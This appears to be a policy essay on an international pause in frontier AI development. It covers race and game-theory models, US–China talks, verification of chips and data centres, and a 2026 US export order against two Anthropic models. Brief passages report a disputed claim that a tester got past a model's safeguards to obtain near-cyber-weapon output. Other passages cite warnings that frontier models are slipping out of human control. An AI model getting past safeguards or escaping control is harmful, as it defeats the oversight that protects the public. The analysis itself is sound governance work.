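Extra teams usually make things worse, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is very skilled and had no need to take risks.

The outcomes in this table also get worse when teams know more about each other, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. AI companies publish their test scores, so they are closer to the bottom row than to the top. Rivals would learn even more about each other from the inspections in a pause agreement. But the model doesn't include agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, merging teams and agreeing to leave the race. They also warn that secrecy makes such agreements harder to reach.

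Two-player models of the AI race leave out most developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could afford to train a frontier model today, so a deal between the United States and China would still cover most of the danger for some years.

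### How long a leader can stop

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, worked out how long a leading country could pause before a follower caught up. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up methods that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion:

follower's speed = own research + 10.6% of the gap per month.

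If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy as it gets closer. It has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research, so the leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months suggests. In a simplified version with steady research,

catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies four times as much as research, *u* is 4 and the ratio is about 2. A six-month lead then lasts for about 12 months of standing still. Without any diffusion, it lasts for about six.

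In Gan's main example, the leader is six months ahead, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up and initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. The six and 12 months are based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan calculated the 81% from them. The model therefore shows how a lead could last twice as long as it looks, but it is not evidence that the American lead would. It also implies that the follower's own research produces only as much progress as 1.7% of the leader's compute would, which seems very low for China.

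The table shows the chance of catastrophe under various policies. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's guess that the leader alone, at full speed, has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe between fully automating coding and building AI that beats top experts at everything. In the left-hand column, the danger ends when the first country reaches the second milestone, for example because it uses its AI to stop the other. In the right-hand column, the follower continues and remains dangerous until it reaches that milestone too.

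| Policy | Danger ends with the first arrival | Danger lasts until both arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader keeps its research on older models | 87% | 97% |
| Leader obeys a monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Leader limits capability research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Leader stops for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries stop for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

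Stopping alone helps a great deal in the left-hand column but hardly at all in the right-hand one. Gan acknowledges that the first-arrival rule is an assumption. It is a big one, because few governments would let a rival shut down their AI programme.

The second and third rows suggest a problem with the proposals in Amodei's essay and with the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling. Keeping research on older models works much like a waiting period. Both rules lower the risk from the leader itself, to 68% and 65%, but raise the risk for the world if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up. A compute cap spreads the delay more evenly. The leader also can't stop research entirely, because if it spends less than about 0.85% of its compute on research, it risks losing the lead before it finishes.

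### How long an agreement can last

Gan then supposes that both countries agree to pause for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and isn't caught, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring.

If the other side catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. A country considering cheating therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

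(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

The required chance of detection is only 32%, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Inspectors must detect a secret programme before the follower catches up, and the time they have shrinks as the pause goes on. The models stay frozen while both countries keep adding chips, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a programme that starts later has more chips and closes the same gap sooner. To keep the chance of detection at 32%, inspectors must work faster, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement before paying for inspections, so it will not pay more than that for them.

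| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes, just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but neither would think it worth the money. Even before then, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because both countries will race if each expects the other to.

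The date depends heavily on the inputs.

| Change to the example | Agreement can hold until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower gets 41% of its progress from diffusion | 2.5 |
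| The follower is six months behind but has equal compute | Never starts |
| The follower's time to react to a cheating leader also shrinks | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, and writes that the values of survival and control behind them are not based on evidence. The game also assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, half the risk in his simulation. With the simulated risks, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather let a cheater win than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible. If the leader's own risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement expires almost immediately.

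Another assumption is that overtaking a leader that has paused counts as winning. In Gan's simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because it has much more research capacity. If the goal is to finish first, the follower has little reason to cheat.

The 18.9-month figure is therefore not a forecast. The shrinking reaction time is a much more robust result, since it appears in every version in which the countries have any time to react. It is a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Growing compute shortens the reaction time, just as it causes the hardware overhang, so an agreement that limited chips as well as training would slow or stop this decline.

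### The American lead over China

Most published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models compare test scores. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at about 3%, another record low.

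Test scores don't measure how long it would take to catch up, which is what matters for a pause, and they leave out models that companies have not released. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months. The trend may also have turned since October. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

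American controls keep the best chips out of China, but Chinese labs had been able to use Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chinese commentators predict that tighter controls will only push the country's firms to become self-sufficient (Asia Times, 2026).

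The disputed copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official calls it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

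How an American slowdown would affect the country's lead over China depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If they rely on it heavily, a slowdown in the United States would slow them too, and a lead of a few months would take longer than that to disappear. If they rely mostly on their own research, they would catch up quickly. American officials who complain that Chinese companies depend on copying therefore have less reason to think that a short pause would give China the lead.

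In Gan's model, slowing diffusion delays the follower more than slowing the growth of its research capacity. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time, while halving the growth of research capacity, roughly what tighter chip controls might do, adds 1.3 months. This favours protecting models and research secrets, as Christiano wants, though the comparison relies on the same doubtful 81%.

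### What China has said and agreed to

Chinese official language about AI risk has become much stronger. In November, an essay from the Communist Party's theoretical journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control and that an intelligence explosion could endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), said he knew of no stronger statement about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised to speed up work on an AI law and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

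Neither is an offer to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that only Washington promotes the idea of a race to superintelligence, but this seems inconsistent with what some Chinese companies are doing. Roussel and colleagues report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not government policy, but Beijing has not stopped it.

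Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold an official dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

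Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some press reports compared to the nuclear hotline. They also agreed on further talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". However, Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, and the Chinese statement in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the talks the AI dialogue. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it threatens humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Bessent announced on 11 November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

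A hotline could help after an accident or when one government wants to ask about something suspicious, but it would not limit what anyone builds. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

### How much time the lead allows

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argues that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone for several years, since few people think its lead is that long, but a much weaker objection to a delay of a few months. It does not apply to a joint pause that both countries keep, because the gap between them would stay the same, so critics of a joint pause have to argue that China would cheat.

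Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Lifland reads Amodei's second essay as implying that a slowdown within the United States could be enough to make the risk very small, though Amodei does not say so outright, and the last of his three steps is coordination with authoritarian governments. The waiting periods Amodei proposes would fit within the lead, because Lifland expects them to gain only a few months. The extra year or two Amodei hopes for probably would not. Even on Gan's generous assumptions, a year-long pause would use up the whole lead, leaving the United States no time to respond if anything went wrong.

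Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary because he wants a slowdown of many years rather than one or two. The right-hand column of Gan's risk table supports his view, since a careful American programme does little good if a careless Chinese one finishes later and causes a catastrophe anyway. Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because fear of AI is growing, and they cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. But a deal also depends on what China's leaders fear, and the Qiushi essay is better evidence of that than an American poll.

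If a deal were impossible, Lifland would want the US government to try to slow China down. But he would pause before negotiating, so China would be catching up during the talks. In Gan's main example, the negotiators would have about a year, or about six months if China relies on its own research. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, which didn't begin until November.

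## Checking that others have stopped

To know whether the other was still training larger models, Washington and Beijing would each need more than an incident hotline. Inspectors would have to find the other country's AI chips, check what the chips were doing, and keep track of the people who know how to improve AI. Critics who call a pause unenforceable usually mean that nobody could do all this. Their case is strong for small secret projects but weak for enormous training runs in well-known data centres, so whether a pause can be enforced depends on what it forbids.

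Much of the detailed research on verification comes from people who want a pause, several of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They have a reason to make verification look feasible, so the gaps they admit deserve particular attention.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

Models and algorithms are easy to copy, but very few companies can make the chips that frontier AI needs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory that goes with them, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but for now a few dozen inspectors in the right factories could see most new AI chips being made.

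The chips also take up a lot of space and power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 of them. Researchers usually count in H100s, a unit named after an Nvidia chip, and 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night.

A trained model needs only a few chips to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks stopping a dangerous model from being trained is far easier than controlling it afterwards. The later a pause starts, the harder it would be to check.

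### Counting chips

Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to the data centre. This would reveal chips that went missing on the way, but not those sold before the tracking began. Manufacturers keep sales records and exporters file customs papers, but there is no international register.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used public information to link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is enough for ten very large training clusters.

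A trusted server could also help to verify a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think the US government could introduce it within about a year. The method doesn't work on chips sitting in a warehouse. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also warn that an owner who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

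### Finding and inspecting data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission, mainly by spotting the centres' cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with calculations from the November 2025 draft agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Size in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | What is visible from outside |
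|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | A very large site with its own power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Far more cooling than a normal building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | 2 years | Nothing unusual |

In a 2025 test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better, but they would also face governments trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s. Electricity records are of limited use because steelworks, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock, and millions of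 ordinary businesses use as much as a 100-chip cluster.

Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it and count the machines. US export officials already do this abroad, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective, though too expensive to do everywhere. Inspections can still fail. A 2026 indictment alleges that smugglers tricked inspectors into believing that servers were still in place when they had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore test that the machines work, in addition to counting them.

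### Confirming what a cluster is running

A pause would probably let companies go on serving existing models, so inspectors would have to tell that work apart from training. The owner could log every job, and inspectors could re-run a random sample to see whether the log was true. Suppose a company disguised a forbidden training run as 300 ordinary jobs and inspectors re-ran 1% of all jobs. Their chance of picking at least one of the 300 would be

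1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This works only if the log is complete. A site with 10,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, so an owner who could not account for 4% of a month might have broken the limit. With 100,000 H100s, the figure is 0.4%. The largest sites are the easiest to find, but their records would have to be almost perfect. A higher limit would make checking much easier. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set it at 10²⁷ FLOP, which the smaller site would need more than three years to reach.

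Re-running jobs also requires a data centre that both countries trust with their secrets, and nobody has built one. Scher and Thiergart favour the cruder method of restricting the cables between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. Inspectors could let groups of perhaps 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but allow very little data in or out of each group. This needs only small changes to existing equipment, and would suit the AI Futures Project's rule that companies may serve customers but not train models.

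Other methods are further off. Engineers could attach a tamper-proof device to each chip to check its work, but Scher and Thiergart thought the device would take up to two years to design and test. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of what a cluster computes, but does not cover undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks on the chips, around them and among the staff, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once.

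If none of this satisfies the other side, the owner can switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors watch. That would work today, but it would shut down the services people use, so governments are unlikely to accept it for long.

### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People working on an algorithm can report it, even though satellites can't detect it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the best ways to find secret projects. Both already exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Relying on informants would work best against large projects in fairly open countries, and worst against a small, loyal team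 in a country that imprisons informants.

Inspectors could also interview researchers, as chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff at the plants they visit. The number of people is manageable. Reports on six leading models from 2024 and 2025 list about 2,700 contributors in total, and Scher estimates that the work of thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matters. If a hundred of the best stopped publishing and moved to the same town, other governments would probably notice. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

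All of these methods depend on secret projects needing people. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a project that used AI systems for nearly all of its research would have far fewer employees who could reveal it.

### The November 2025 draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for using these methods and includes a draft treaty of 15 articles. The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council on which each has a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections.

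| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Owning a cluster | Above 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Must be in a monitored site |

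These limits are very strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 was trained with about four times the maximum compute. SB 1047 would have applied only at a hundred times the maximum or more. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained above the limit by mid-2025.

The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so somebody with an unregistered cluster could run small experiments but could not break the ban quickly. Larger clusters would have to move to monitored sites within 120 days, although big data centres could stay in place and admit inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

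The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own timetable. Under the schedule in an appendix, inspectors would monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The largest clusters hold most of the world's chips, so most chips would be monitored quickly. But many countries would break the agreement in its first year simply because they had not yet found all their small clusters.

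Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

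The veto is a serious weakness. The council can order an inspection only if all its members agree, so China or the United States could block a search on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, though no country has ever requested one. Each government could still act on its own intelligence, but a threat of air strikes is much more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power.

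Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They suggest hotlines, advance notice of large training runs and shared lists of data centres as first steps towards it. They believed the agreement would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but they warn that advances in AI could make it ineffective.

In August 2025 Scher and colleagues assumed that existing models could not do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. That assumption already looks out of date, because METR has since found that AI's help nearly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models were improving. Under an agreement signed now, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask the models to do, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much harder.

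### Why research is harder to police

A limit on cluster size goes out of date just as a limit on training compute does. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below one chip within three years to have the same effect. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year.

The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, make it possible to spread training across unmonitored sites, or lead to better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

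Scher's 2026 paper explains why such a ban is difficult to check. About half the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used fewer than eight H100s, and the draft agreement lets anyone own 16 without telling the inspectors. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight in the world.

Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so a group doing secret research would eventually want to test its ideas on a big cluster. Inspectors could therefore have software check the code of every training run on monitored chips. A method that nobody had published or approved would probably have come from forbidden research. Inspectors could also test new models for improvements that the permitted methods didn't explain. A state with its own hidden cluster would escape both checks.

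Scher lists 28 methods of checking. For companies that have declared their work, the best are automatic reviews of their code and of what their models are doing, because these can raise an alarm without showing trade secrets to foreigners. Full-time auditors, like Amodei's embedded evaluators, would help too. The easiest methods to introduce are interviews, whistleblower schemes, intelligence work and signed statements from several employees that no banned research is going on. A determined cheat could arrange false statements, though.

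A ban would deter many people even without inspections, since most researchers want a legal job and most investors want a legal business. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, 10% of the effort would turn a threefold yearly gain into one of about 12%, and the 16-chip limit would take 25 years to shrink to one chip. A lot therefore depends on this guess, which Scher calls speculative. It also concerns human effort, and the threat of prison would not deter AI systems that can do research.

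The checks could also do harm. A government allowed to read researchers' messages and approve their publications could use that power against critics, or stop safe work by mistake. Scher acknowledges these risks. They are one of the stronger arguments for preferring a short pause, which could probably work without most of these powers.

### What export controls have shown

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but many have got through. According to *5G CATS* (2026), about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reportedly reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025. That would buy roughly 32,000 H100s at 2025 prices, which could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in nine hours if they were all in one place. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025.

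Investigators have also been slow. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people over exports that had allegedly gone on for almost three years. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on an indictment alleging shipments worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. The investigators worked from shipping and payment records, a method that works for convicting smugglers but is far too slow to stop a training run.

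Even the highest estimate of smuggled chips is only about 5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. Smuggling on that scale is tolerable if the aim is to keep China behind, but not if the aim is to enforce a ban on superintelligence, because the danger then depends on how many chips a secret project has, however small their share of the world total.

But these figures probably overstate how many chips would evade a joint agreement. The Chinese government now has no reason to stop chips from entering China, but under an agreement it would have promised to register them. The US agency in charge of export controls is also small and uses outdated technology. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a good place to try out checks that an AI agreement would need later.

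### Other ways round the checks

Someone who can't buy chips may be able to rent them abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls alone do not show who is using a chip over the internet, a gap that Washington's November licensing rule tries to narrow. An international agreement would deal with most of this problem, since chips rented in member countries would be monitored. Customers could still rent from data centres in countries that had not joined.

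A developer could also spread one training run over many sites, each too small to attract attention. This used to be impractical because the sites had to exchange so much data, but the methods are improving. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were already worried about sites with around 5,000 chips working together. The draft agreement counts chips working on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, and limits the memory of small clusters. Inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected. Barnett suggests internet providers could look for unusual traffic, but thinks a skilled opponent might disguise it.

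Training methods that need less compute would weaken nearly every check, because a smaller cluster is harder to find. Barnett classes this problem as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. Governments could in principle reverse other failures, such as the scattering of chips across many hidden sites, but at great expense.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A government can keep inspectors out of military bases, falsify its register and order its officials to say nothing. Other countries might not be able to tell an honest register from a false one, so suspicion could destroy an agreement even if nobody was cheating. Inspectors could deter most cheats without catching every one. In Gan's example, a one-in-three chance of timely detection was enough, though the time available for detection shrank as the pause went on.

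### The comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 facilities. It uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation detectors and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, so inspecting the largest sites would be a similar-sized job. The same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres used more than 0.1 megawatts, which is at least 14 times the number of sites the nuclear agency monitors. Not all of these data centres contain AI chips, but somebody would have to find out which do.

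Nuclear inspectors also have some advantages over AI inspectors. Uranium gives off radiation and, unlike an AI model, can't be copied. A country needs years to build the plants for a bomb, while one with enough hidden chips could train a forbidden model in days.

Nuclear inspection has a good but imperfect record. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India and Pakistan built nuclear weapons, and most people believe Israel did too. North Korea signed, left and then tested a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned of undeclared work in both Iran and North Korea partly from other countries' intelligence services, which supports Scher and colleagues' preference for spies and informants. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than many people once feared, and by that standard the treaty has worked. Scher and colleagues want a stricter standard because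 they believe a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone.

Treaties without inspectors have a worse record. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and Boris Yeltsin later admitted that Moscow had violated it.

### How an agreement would end

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined how eight sets of treaties on weapons and the environment end, and found that none defines success. The treaties specify how long they last or how a country can leave. An AI agreement needs more than that, because most of its supporters want to build advanced AI eventually.

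Finke considers several tests for when to lift the limits. The signatories could wait for experts to agree that the danger had fallen, but governments might not accept the experts' verdict. They could wait for a long period without accidents, but safe use of today's models would be little evidence that stronger ones are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose. A fixed date is easy to check but has nothing to do with safety, and companies would spend the last months getting ready to race.

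Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit in steps. If the signatories could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Scher and colleagues would set no time limit, and would lift the ban only when alignment researchers had had years of success and governments had dealt with misuse and other dangers.

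The two plans therefore have opposite results in a deadlock. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse unless the signatories agree to keep them, so a government that wanted to start racing again could end them by refusing every proposal. Under the plan of Scher and colleagues, the limits stay until both the United States and China agree to lift them, so either could hold up safe AI for decades. People who fear extinction will prefer to risk delaying safe AI, but governments are more likely to sign an agreement that risks letting the race restart.

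Countries will also want a clause that lets them withdraw in an emergency. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea used one to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Finke would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if an outsider started catching up. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, and the departing country would have to hand over or disable all its large clusters before leaving.

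If the United States or China left and kept its chips, four months' notice would give the other countries very little time to prepare. The country leaving could pass the draft's training limit within hours of the notice running out. A great power that had decided to leave would be unlikely to give up its data centres first. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

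## Legal powers, regulators and the money to pay for them

To keep a promise to pause AI development, a government would need the legal power to stop its own companies. As of December 2026, no American law plainly lets an official halt a training run. The US government once stretched its export rules to make a company withdraw models already in use. The European Commission can order a model off the European market. China has required companies to register public chatbots with the state since 2023, so Beijing can block a chatbot's release by refusing to register it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot ban them.

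### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest and strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

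Two weeks later, the department exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. The models came back the next day.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the models were. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards and obtained something close to a working cyber weapon. Sacks also said, by Rozenshtein's account, that Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly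 had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. The defence secretary, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order.

A single letter took two frontier models off the world market in an evening. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the letter and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). The episode shows that a frontier model can be stopped quickly, but this was an unusually easy case because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled and obeyed at once. The same letter would have done little to stop a model whose weights the public had already downloaded.

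The order also didn't stop anyone from training a model. It could have slowed research by shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees, but Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem.

### Whether the order was lawful

The Commerce Department cited two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows it to require a licence when something might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners worldwide.

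It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as receiving an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the technology. Three of the export bureau's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, put the remote use of cloud software outside the rules. In January the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests most members thought the law did not yet cover it.

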